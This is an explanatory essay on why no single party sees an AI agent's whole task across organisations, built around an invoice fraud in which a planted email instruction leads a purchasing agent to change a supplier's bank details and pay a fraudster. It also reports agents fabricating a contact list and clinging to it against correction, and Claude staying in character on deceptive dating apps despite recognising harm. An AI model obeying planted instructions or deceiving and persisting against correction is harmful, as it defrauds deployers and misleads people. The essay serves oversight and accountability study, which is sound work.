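# Fragmented visibility in the oversight of autonomous AI agents

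## What an AI agent does across systems, and who records each part

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by planning, using tools and reacting to the results. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. They do much of their work in software owned by other organisations, such as email providers, shops and banks. Each organisation records its own part of the task. This leads to fragmented visibility, where nobody has a record of the whole task even though every step may be recorded somewhere.

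An action chain is a whole task, including every step that an agent and its helpers take across all systems. A joined record links the records from several systems to show one action chain, and its holder is whoever keeps it or has the power to assemble it. Some people think the holder should be the companies that build or run the agents, some favour a common body, and others think nobody should have a single joined record.

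### How an agent acts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces output such as text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns that output into action. For example, when the model writes a request to search an inbox for invoices, the harness runs the search and includes the result in the model's next input. Such a request is a tool call, and a tool can be almost anything with a software interface, including a calendar, a database or a payment form.

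An agent can also hand work to another agent, along with some of the authority that a person or organisation delegated to it for the task. Coding agents already start other agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. In other cases, the second agent comes from a different company, runs on a different model and communicates with the first through a shared protocol. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that one such protocol treats agents as opaque, so that they can cooperate without revealing their memory, their logic or how their tools work. This protects private data and trade secrets, but the record on the first agent's side may then contain only the request it sent and the answer it received.

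An AI agent has a developer, the company that trains the model and usually serves it to others, and a deployer, the company that uses the agent for its own tasks or for its customers. OpenAI is both the developer and deployer of Dots, the personal assistants inside ChatGPT, which it opened to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user gives it access to.

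The agent reaches other organisations' systems through those accounts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an everyday case in which the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the dot has to sign in to a website, it can use a saved password once the user approves the login. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), it then stays signed in until the session expires. The shop's records may show only that a customer's account asked for a refund.

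Businesses have moved more cautiously. The retailer Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, and for now the suppliers' negotiators are human. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected several agents and none that did so across business functions. An example with two cooperating agents is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice, but it shows the problem on a small scale.

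### A purchasing agent and a planted instruction

A manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to handle suppliers' invoices. It runs on a model that the manufacturer accesses directly through the model's developer. A second agent maintains the supplier file, the part of the accounts system that holds each supplier's bank details. It runs on another developer's model, which the manufacturer rents through a cloud host, a company that runs models on its own computers for paying customers. The purchasing agent has permission to read the invoice mailbox, ask the second agent for corrections to the supplier file, approve invoices that match a purchase order, and order payment.

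A fraudster breaks into a supplier's mailbox and emails the manufacturer from the supplier's real address. The attached invoice is genuine, for $38,000 of goods that the manufacturer has received. Lower down, in small print that a person would probably skip, the fraudster has written an instruction for an AI system to update the supplier's account number before paying, claiming that the supplier has changed banks.

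1. The purchasing agent reads the email and treats the planted text as part of its task.
2. It asks the second agent to change the supplier's bank details, and the second agent does so.
3. It checks the invoice against the order and the delivery note, finds that they match, and approves it.
4. It orders the payment, and the bank sends $38,000 to the account now on file, which belongs to the fraudster.

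Both agents acted within their permissions, and nobody broke into the manufacturer's systems. The manufacturer had authorised each step, but no one there had agreed to pay a stranger.

Security specialists call this trick prompt injection, and developers treat it as a current risk. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a mode with extra protection against it in June 2026. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says the protections Dots has against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

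The handover between the two agents is itself a weak point. Reid and colleagues note that an agent tends to assume that another agent's request is properly authorized. When the requesting agent lacks the power to take the action itself, this failure is known by an older security term, "confused deputy". Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action. In the manufacturer's case, a permissions check alone would not have caught the fraud, because the purchasing agent was allowed to request corrections. The second agent would also have had to refer the change to a person or find out that the new account number came from an email.

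### What each party records

Of the outside parties, the developer of the purchasing agent's model may hold the most. Its model had to receive the email's text before it could follow the planted instruction, and the requests to change the bank details and to pay were the model's own output. OpenAI logs use of its models to detect abuse, and by default it keeps those logs, which may include prompts (the text that goes into the model) and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also deletes business customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days as a rule, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

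That record is incomplete. Both developers offer some customers zero data retention, under which they do not keep prompts and responses after processing a request. The developer may also not know whose work it is looking at. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. OpenAI has begun to introduce a system that examines related interactions together without showing the content to its staff.

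The second developer is in a weaker position. It would not see what the agent running on its model did, because the manufacturer uses the model through a cloud host. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS rents out models, the developer does not receive customers' prompts or outputs. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days for three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and may review them. It keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8.

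The deployer can have the fullest record, but only if it makes one. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, full logging on Bedrock is off until the customer turns it on. The logs then go to the customer's account, and each entry includes the time, the model, the identity that made the call, the request and the response. The logging covers only calls made through one of the service's entry points.

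The table applies these rules to the manufacturer. The last three rows illustrate what an email service, an accounts system and a bank would ordinarily hold.

| Party | What it records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the purchasing agent's model | The email's text and the model's output at each step, for up to 30 days unless the customer has zero data retention | How the second agent made the change; who owns the new account |
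| Developer of the second agent's model | None of the second agent's prompts or responses | The whole chain |
| Cloud host | For some models, the second agent's prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | The original email, unless the first agent passed it on; the approval and the payment |
| Deployer (the manufacturer) | Its agents' permissions, and as much of their work as it chose to log | Who controls the supplier's mailbox; who owns the new account; similar emails to other companies |
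| Email service | Sender, time, and the message itself | Anything the agent did after reading it |
| Accounts system | Old and new bank details, the login that changed them, the approved invoice | Where the new details came from |
| Bank | A valid order from a known customer, and the receiving account | The email; how recently the supplier's details changed |

Each non-empty row looks like ordinary business. Reid and colleagues call the general condition "cross-organisational opacity", meaning that each organisation keeps its own logs, identity systems and monitoring, and these do not fit together by default. Combining the rows would help, but even complete records of every part can fail to show their combined effect.

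### Stopping, reconstructing and answering for a chain

The purposes of oversight here are to spot the problem in time to stop it, to reconstruct it afterwards, and to know who is answerable. Each places different demands on a record.

The time to stop the fraud is between the change of bank details and the payment, which could be seconds apart when two agents work without a pause. A short alert that someone had changed this supplier's account today and that a large payment to it was waiting would be enough, as long as it reached a person or program with the power to hold the money. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after the payment "records consent too late". By then the manufacturer cannot reverse the transfer by itself and depends on the banks' cooperation, on contracts or on the courts, all of which move at human speed.

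Investigators can take their time reconstructing an incident, but they need detailed records that last long enough to be used. If the supplier waits 45 days before asking why nobody has paid, the developer's and the cloud host's 30-day records will normally be gone, and investigators will have only the manufacturer's own logs. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to keep each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate outputs and the context it was working from. An ordinary list of completed transactions would omit the email's influence on the agent, which is the only thing that explains the loss.

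A good reconstruction of events is not enough to establish who is answerable. Reid and colleagues distinguish between which agent caused an outcome and who authorised that agent. Shared logins can prevent investigators from establishing either: if the two agents used the same account in the accounts system, its history would show one user changing the bank details and approving the invoice. Separate logins would show which agent did what, but would leave open who bears the loss. Candidates include the manager who set the permissions, the developer whose model followed the planted text and the supplier whose mailbox was open to the fraudster.

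Shi and DiFranzo, computer scientists at Lehigh University, argue that a log is only evidence, and that accountability also needs someone with the standing to question that evidence and require a correction. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which safeguards were clearly visible. They found records of what the agent did, or ways of monitoring it, in 37. Only 6 made clear where checkpoints were placed, 2 a means of recovery, and 1 a way for people to challenge an action. The counts cannot show how common such controls are, because the sample leaned towards technically detailed sources and companies may have controls that they do not publish. They do suggest that published work on agents covers keeping evidence far more than acting on it.

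Different people also need different amounts of evidence. An engineer looking for the fault wants every step. The unpaid supplier needs only the action that affected it, the organisation responsible, and a way to get the problem put right. Giving the supplier the full log could expose the manufacturer's other business.

### Who governs the agents

How much of this an organisation can do alone depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum of common governance that binds any two agents that interact:

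- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, and can set their permissions and require logs from all of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under agreed rules. The members may write the rules together, or a single party such as an online marketplace may set them.
- In open environments, agents meet with no common authority over them. Shared standards are voluntary, and the safest starting assumption is that the other side may be hostile.

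The manufacturer belongs in the first tier because it deploys both agents, and Reid and colleagues count a model run by an outside vendor as part of the deployer's agent. It could therefore give each agent its own login, keep full logs of both, and hold any payment to an account that has just changed. Reid and colleagues regard attribution failures as tractable at this tier, which seems right for what the two agents did. But the tiers classify agents, and a bank or an email service is not an agent in this sense. Even in the simplest tier, the manufacturer cannot order the receiving bank to say who opened the fraudster's account.

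The case would be classified differently if the supplier also used an agent. If both companies traded through a marketplace with rules for agents, the governance would be federated, and the marketplace could require shared identities and signed records from each. If the supplier's agent began answering emails with no agreement in place, the manufacturer would be in an open environment and might not know it. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers includes an outside agent as soon as one of them starts using one, and that its owner may still assume every agent in the system is its own. Consumer products such as Dots make this mistake more likely, since a shop can end up dealing with thousands of agents that it never chose to connect to and whose records it has no right to demand.

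## Why complete records of every part can still hide the whole

Even if every party to the purchasing fraud handed over its records, an investigator would still have to work out which entries belong together, which step mattered, and on whose authority the agents acted. Reid and colleagues use the term causal attribution for finding the agent or step that produced an outcome, and they describe three ways in which it fails. One of these covers both gaps in the record and records that do not connect. Those need different remedies, so it is clearer to count four failures:

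- A record is missing.
- The records exist, but nothing links them.
- The links exist, but it is unclear which step was decisive.
- No single step was decisive, because the harm came from the combination.

More logging can fill a gap in the record, but it can leave the other problems exactly as they were.

### Missing records

In the manufacturer's case, the second agent's records are the most likely to be incomplete, because the manufacturer may never have turned on full logging for that agent. Without full logging, an investigator could see the purchasing agent's request go in and the new bank details come out, but not whether the second agent checked anything in between.

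A record of an action can also omit the reason for it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes what happened, which an execution log covers, from why the action was authorised. With agents, the information about why is in the prompts, the text the model was working from and its reasoning, all of which may disappear when the task ends. The accounts system's entry for the change of bank details is complete by the system's standards, but it has no field for the email that prompted the change.

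### Records that nothing links

Linking means establishing that records in different systems belong to the same action chain. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, illustrate a failure of linking with a mortgage application that four agents process in turn. The first assesses the applicant's credit, the second verifies his income, the third values the property, and the last decides. Each keeps a full log of its work, including its reasoning and the policies it checked, in its own database. The credit agent uses the income the applicant stated and estimates that debt payments would take up 32% of it. The income agent uses payslips and tax records and gets 35.3%, still under the 43% limit. The last agent approves the loan.

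Six months later, a regulator picks this application for a fair-lending review and asks how the decision was made. All four databases use the same application number, so the entries are easy to find, but the number doesn't show which entry led to which. No entry records how the credit agent's 32% fed into the income agent's work, or how the last agent interpreted the increase. The examiner cannot tell whether the higher figure raised doubts about the applicant's honesty, or whether a person granted an exception. Nguyen and colleagues invented this scenario with the help of generative AI, so it explains the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

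The records of the purchasing fraud don't even share a case number. The email service has a message identifier, the developer a request identifier, the accounts system an invoice number and the bank a payment reference. A patient investigator could probably match the entries for a single $38,000 payment by amount and time. But at a company whose agents handle a thousand invoices a day, many entries would fall within the same few seconds.

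Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain when it happens between organisations, and their remedies include a shared way of identifying agents and the people behind them. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer, so in open environments there may be nobody with the standing to issue such identities. Ordinary customer accounts present a similar difficulty. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider cannot tell from its request log alone whether separate accounts serve one actor.

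### Which delegation an action belongs to

A log can record what caused an action and still omit the task the action was for. A trace records which operations caused which others, linked by a shared identifier. A delegation is the authority that a person or organisation gives an agent for a task. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026), who work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, prove that ordinary logs and traces cannot, in general, show which delegation an action belongs to.

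The result matters to the manufacturer as soon as its purchasing agent has more than one job. Suppose the accounts manager has asked it to pay the week's invoices, and the purchasing manager has asked it to help tidy up the supplier file. At 10:02 it asks the second agent to change a supplier's bank details. That request is routine if it is part of the tidying but a warning sign if it is part of paying that supplier's invoice, and the log entry is the same either way.

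The formal set-up has four parts:

- *E* is the set of recorded events. Each event has attributes, such as who acted, what they did, to which resource, when, and with what outcome.
- *C* is the set of causal links, meaning pairs of events in which one led to the other.
- *D* is the set of delegations.
- *R* is the relation between delegations and events. The pair (*d*, *e*) belongs to *R* when event *e* took place under delegation *d*.

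An investigator has *E*, the attributes and *C*. *R* is hidden, and the question is whether anyone can work it out from the rest.

Mishra and Sharad illustrate the problem with six events. One agent works under two delegations at once, and its actions in Drive (a file store), Slack (a chat service) and Confluence (a company wiki) fall into two traces, A and B. The last two columns of the table show different ways to assign the same events to the delegations.

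| Event | Action | Trace | Delegation, if it follows the trace | Delegation, on another assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | 1 | 2 |

Both assignments are plausible. If the delegations match the traces, one person asked the agent to combine two files into a third, and another asked it to post a summary of a chat and a wiki page. Under the other assignment, one person asked for a post based on a file and a chat, and another asked for a new file based on a different file and the wiki. If the file in event 1 contains salaries, it matters a good deal which task the agent opened it for. The traces can't establish which task it was, because one delegation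 can start several unconnected traces, and a single trace can run through more than one delegation when an agent passes on part of its authority.

The last column departs from the paper. Mishra and Sharad present grouping by trace and grouping by tool as the two rival assignments, but these are identical in their list because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else. The slip does not affect the proof, which allows any grouping. A later example in the paper avoids it, with five events in a document store and Slack that each have their own trace. Those events look like one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when grouped by trace.

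The proof treats logging as a function that takes in everything, including *R*, and returns only *E*, the attributes and *C*. With two delegations and at least two events, there is more than one way to divide the events so that each delegation covers at least one. Changing the division changes *R* but not the log, because nothing in the log depends on *R*. Different inputs therefore give the same output, so nobody can work out *R* from the log. With six events and two delegations, there are 62 possible assignments, and all of them produce the same log.

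The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. If nothing in the log depends on the delegation, no one can identify the delegation from the log alone. Investigators often know more than the log contains. They may know when each delegation began or what it permitted, and either could rule out many of the 62. So the result shows that they cannot be certain from the log alone, but it doesn't show how often an informed guess would be wrong.

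Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why it is not enough to stamp every event with a session number, and all three could arise in the purchasing case. The second agent runs on a different service and would open a separate session, so one delegation would have two numbers. If the payment timed out and the purchasing agent tried again after lunch, the retry would get another number. And a plain number would not show that the second agent was acting on authority passed on by the purchasing agent. A search for everything that followed from the accounts manager's request could therefore miss the change to the bank details.

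A delegation number would come closer, but a text field alone would not be enough. Mishra and Sharad also want rules for who may issue the number and how it is tied to a verified person, a record of which delegation came from which, and a way to distinguish an action that had no delegation from one whose number was lost. In their proposal, a gateway that an agent's tool calls pass through would attach this information as each action happens.

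The theorem assumes that logs carry no delegation label, so it does not apply to a system that records one properly. It also concerns attribution, not intent. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. Labels would group all four actions under one request, making it easy to see the scope widen, but not to tell whether the agent had misjudged the task or followed an instruction that someone had planted in a document. In the fraud case, a label would likewise link the change of bank details to the invoice job, but the investigator would still need the email to understand the change.

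### From the agent to a person

Reid and colleagues use the term principal attribution for tracing an agent back to the person or organisation answerable for its actions. Attribution can fail even after an investigator has found the agent at fault. The agent may have used shared credentials, such as a login not assigned to any one person. It may also serve several people, with no record in the log of whom it was serving on each task. The purchasing agent with two managers would have this problem if the accounts system recorded only the agent's name. Or the organisation may never have recorded an owner for the agent in its identity system.

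*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the result an "attribution gap", in which every agent has a valid identity but nobody has preserved the chain back to the task that a human authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper infers that, if the survey is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack the means to hold anyone accountable. This overstates what the survey found, because it counted organisations rather than deployments, and an organisation that can trace its agents in most but not all of its environments would still fall outside the 28%.

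Reid and colleagues say that mature identity standards can already close these gaps within a single organisation. That is plausible for shared accounts and missing owners, which are familiar problems with human staff.

### Linked records and an unclear cause

Once the records are complete and linked, the investigator can follow the fraud from the email to the payment. The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it, and every step here meets that test. The manufacturer would have kept its money if the purchasing agent had ignored the planted text, if the second agent had refused the change, if the approval had covered the bank details as well as the goods, or if the payment had been delayed a day. Which step counts as decisive depends on what the investigator wants to fix. The model's developer would look at why the agent treated text in an email as an instruction,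 while the manufacturer might care more that nothing delayed a payment to a new account.

Reid and colleagues describe a real case with the same difficulty. In mid-2025, four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event together. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a convincing name, which the agents then took as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist. o3's invention started the trouble, but it might have ended there without the empty file, and the agents' stored memories helped the belief survive correction.

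Reid and colleagues' invented example of an unauthorised purchase is just as hard to attribute to one step. A company lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. They blame how the company set up its permission system, but someone else might blame the manager who entered the wrong figure.

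Software does not yet resolve such cases reliably. Some tools ask a language model to name the responsible agent and step, and others rerun the task with an edited message or plan to see whether the outcome changes. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that, even with full traces, such tools identify the decisive step in only about a third of failed runs. The way the tools are tested may partly explain this low rate. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) reports that the developers of MP-Bench, a benchmark for this task, argue that a failure involving several agents often has more than one plausible explanation, and that a single correct answer is an artefact of benchmark design. If so, some of the tools' wrong answers may be defensible, but a manufacturer would still have little help in deciding what to change.

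### When the harm comes from the combination

Asking whether the harm would have happened without a given step can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose two agents had both read the fraudster's email and requested the same change to the supplier file. Either request would have been enough, so removing only one makes no difference, and the test identifies neither as a cause. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a system for auditing agents that assigns half the responsibility to each request instead of arbitrarily naming one culprit. It first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a third request that arrived after the money had gone. It can also count omissions, and it flags participants that only passed on what others had sent them. The calculation becomes very hard as the number of possible causes grows, so the system works on limited slices of an incident. It is designed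 to miss a cause rather than accuse the wrong party.

Splitting the blame works when each of a few causes would have been enough by itself, but it helps less when every action is harmless and only the total does damage. Suppose there is no fraudster, and the manufacturer has $700,000 in its account and owes $350,000 in wages on Friday. Several copies of the purchasing agent each handle some of the suppliers, 40 of which offer a discount for early payment. Each copy checks that the account can cover the invoice it is handling, then pays. By Thursday, 40 payments of $10,000 have gone out, and the remaining $300,000 is too little for the wages. Every payment was within the agents' permissions and saved the company money, and cancelling any one of them would still have left the account short.

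Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, meaning that the harm emerges from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions, and an investigator can attribute it only to the participating agents together. A joined record would still help the manufacturer, since someone could add up the payments and compare the total with the wages due, but no single entry would prompt anyone to do so. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance who answers for such outcomes, such as the system's owner or whoever approves its actions, so that accountability does not depend on finding a decisive step. In this case, the accountable person might be the manager who let the agents pay early without setting the wages aside.

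When agents belong to different companies, nobody may be in a position to combine their records. Reid and colleagues describe an online marketplace where several sellers each use an agent to set prices and instruct it to maximise profit. Each agent learns that competitors match a price cut, which leaves all the sellers worse off, and that they often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level, though the agents never exchange messages about them. A seller could keep a perfect log of its own agent, read all of it, and find only sensible reactions to the market.

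## The case for the companies that build or deploy the agent

The developer and the deployer are the obvious candidates to hold a joined record because they already have much of it. The developer receives the text that goes into the model, and the deployer decides what the agent may do and gives it the logins it needs. Few people explicitly argue that either should hold the record, but there is an implicit case for the developer in developers' accounts of how they catch misuse, and for the deployer in the security industry's advice to businesses.

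### What the developer can see

Suppose the fraudster who targeted the manufacturer sent similar invoices to 40 other companies. Each company would have one odd email among thousands. If all their agents ran on the same developer's model, the developer could find the same planted instruction in 41 customers' prompts and block it before most of them had paid.

The developer may also have evidence that the deployer cannot collect. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, because competitors were using the full version to train their own models. A manufacturer whose agent ran on Claude could log everything the model returned and still lack the full reasoning behind the change of bank details.

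Anthropic argues that developers have a view of real-world misuse "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". A social media site usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see it earlier, while people are still planning it and writing the material. It can then block their requests or ban their accounts.

One of the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 supports this argument. A person who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude, together with agents that operate a web browser, to find and order goods with both civilian and military uses. The goods included German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, to be bought through a distributor in China. The distributor would have received a routine quote request from an unnamed research organisation.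 Anthropic had drafts of such requests, calculations of each middleman's markup, and briefings in which the buyer told a director that the aim was to get around European trade controls. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". The briefings showed what the requests were for, and Anthropic was probably the only outside company that had both.

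Developers can also link accounts and websites that look unrelated. Anthropic traced about 70 news sites posing as independent local newsrooms to a single account and a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles. Some of the evidence, such as the sites' common hosting, came from outside Claude. In another case, Anthropic attributed more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's output to train Alibaba's models. Sun and colleagues proved that this can't be done from request logs alone, but Anthropic also uses information about the accounts, such as signs that they belong to a network that resells access.

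The share of misuse that developers catch is much harder to estimate. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed, and it publishes only the most notable and novel cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company relies on intelligence partners and public sources as well as its own detection tools, and some investigations start with these outside sources. For example, Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

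### Where the developer's view stops

A wrongdoer can divide the work among several developers' models. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played people looking for a partner, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio also paid real people to appear on the apps and make video calls. Another developer's model suggested replies for them, and a third model produced profile images.

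Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic concluded that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. In a few cases, including when users disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, which probably helped the investigators. If it had used another company's model, Anthropic might have had only the conversations. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers, which would not have had the conversations in their own logs.

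OpenAI has faced the same problem. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on its intelligence and investigations team, told reporters in October 2025 that investigators have "just a glimpse" of how such actors use a particular model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. A Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts had used it to refine software for sending phishing messages, and wanted to run that software on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

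A later case suggests that a campaign can continue after a developer's model refuses to help. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused and the user went quiet. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

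OpenAI's researchers searched the web for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found it on several platforms, attached to memes that the company's models did not appear to have made. Few people had seen them, and some of the videos had fewer than ten views. The refusal kept OpenAI's models from helping the campaign, but it also meant that OpenAI could no longer see the work. The company learned what happened next only because the user returned for help with editing.

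The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, running on the operation's own machines. When a model runs on a private machine, its developer normally receives no record of its use. Offline tools can also make a ban less effective. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked offline.

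Even when one developer handles all of an operation's AI work, most of the consequences occur outside its systems. Anthropic says of propaganda campaigns that "Our visibility into these operations ends once it’s live", and it relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn what happened next. Similarly, OpenAI could not verify how much a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, was earning. The scammers used ChatGPT to write to victims and keep financial records, and their inputs suggested that they were making thousands of dollars a day.

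Zero data retention creates another gap. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making a virus more transmissible. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what the scientists were asking. But its developers worked on it through Claude accounts outside that service, and had built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

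A developer can also blame the wrong customer. Software calls a model with an API key, a kind of password, and anyone who steals the key can make requests that seem to come from its owner. Anthropic describes one political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. A developer that built a joined record from those requests would attribute the attacks to the keys' owners.

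Google has a broader view, partly because it does more than develop models. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on both the use of Google's own model, Gemini, and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. CyberInsider reports that the September edition included a criminal who used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. In November, the group covered misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) describes how attackers give a target to freely available software, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents. Google could not have learned all of this from Gemini's logs alone. Its reports are better evidence for combining a developer's records with those of a cloud host and an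 investigator than for relying on the developer.

### What the deployer knows

A developer with a perfect log would still not know what each task was for. When the purchasing agent asks for new bank details, the developer can see that an email prompted the request. But the log does not show whether someone in the accounts department had already phoned the supplier to confirm the change, which the manufacturer can find out by asking.

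*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* puts the deployer directly below the human user in the chain of authority. The deployer selects the models and tools, sets the policies, supplies the credentials and takes operational responsibility. The paper argues that the system should check an agent's authority at each tool call, including "whose authority is exercised, for what task". In the manufacturer's case, the answer depends on which manager gave the agent the job and what that manager was allowed to delegate. The manufacturer has both facts, but the model's developer would know them only if someone had included them in a prompt.

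The use of several models is also less of a problem for the deployer. The manufacturer can log the tool calls of both its agents, for instance at a gateway, even though they run on different developers' models, and it can keep those logs for years. It can also intervene more precisely. A developer can block a request or ban an account, but the manufacturer can withdraw one agent's login to the supplier file, or hold one payment, while the rest of the week's invoices go through.

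The Cloud Security Alliance takes this side, advising businesses to tie every meaningful action to an agent, the person or system that started it, and the permission that applied at the time. Its slogan, from *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), is "If you can’t trace agents, you can’t trust agents". A deployer that followed this advice would have a joined record of everything its agents did inside the company.

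### How well deployers trace their agents

Most deployers do not have such a record yet. The Alliance bases its advice on the survey in which only 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions in all their environments, meaning all the clouds and in-house systems where the agents run. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not do it at all, and 16% were unsure.

Strata, which sells software for managing digital identities, commissioned the survey. The Alliance's article recommends that organisations invest in "unified identity orchestration", which is Strata's line of business. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but both organisations had a reason to present them as a crisis. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (Strata, 2026) gives the sample as a little over 285 IT and security professionals, so the 28% comes to about 80 people. Even a random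 sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The answers also date from September and October 2025, and companies' use of agents has changed a good deal since then.

Strata says that 28% of respondents can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor, but the Alliance describes the same result as tracing them "to a human or system". The Alliance's version is an easier test, because tracing an action to a scheduling program would count even if no person could be identified. If its wording is closer to the survey question, the share who can always find a responsible human could be lower than 28%.

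Other answers in the same survey suggest why tracing fails. Although 45% of respondents had end-to-end tracing of agents' sessions, only 28% could trace actions everywhere. Some may have had tracing in only part of the company, and others may have had session records that did not show on whose behalf the agent was working. Shared logins are another likely reason tracing fails, since 35% relied on shared service accounts to identify their agents. In a second survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran with the identity company Aembit, more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

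Many deployers also discover problems too late to prevent harm. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 39% of organisations relied only on logging and monitoring after the event, while 32% used checks while the agent was running. A manufacturer in the first group could reconstruct the fraud fairly well, but only after sending the money. When organisations step in, they often use blunt methods. In the Aembit survey, 49% contained an agent by disabling its identity or cancelling its access tokens and 42% by shutting down the computing environment it ran in, but only 33% could change its permissions in real time.

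These are failures of practice, and a determined company could fix most of them. They weaken the claim that deployers already know what their agents are doing, but not the claim that deployers are well placed to find out, at least for work inside the company.

### Where the deployer's reach ends

The manufacturer can demand logs only from its own agents, not from the receiving bank, a supplier's agent or the 40 other companies that the fraudster may have targeted.

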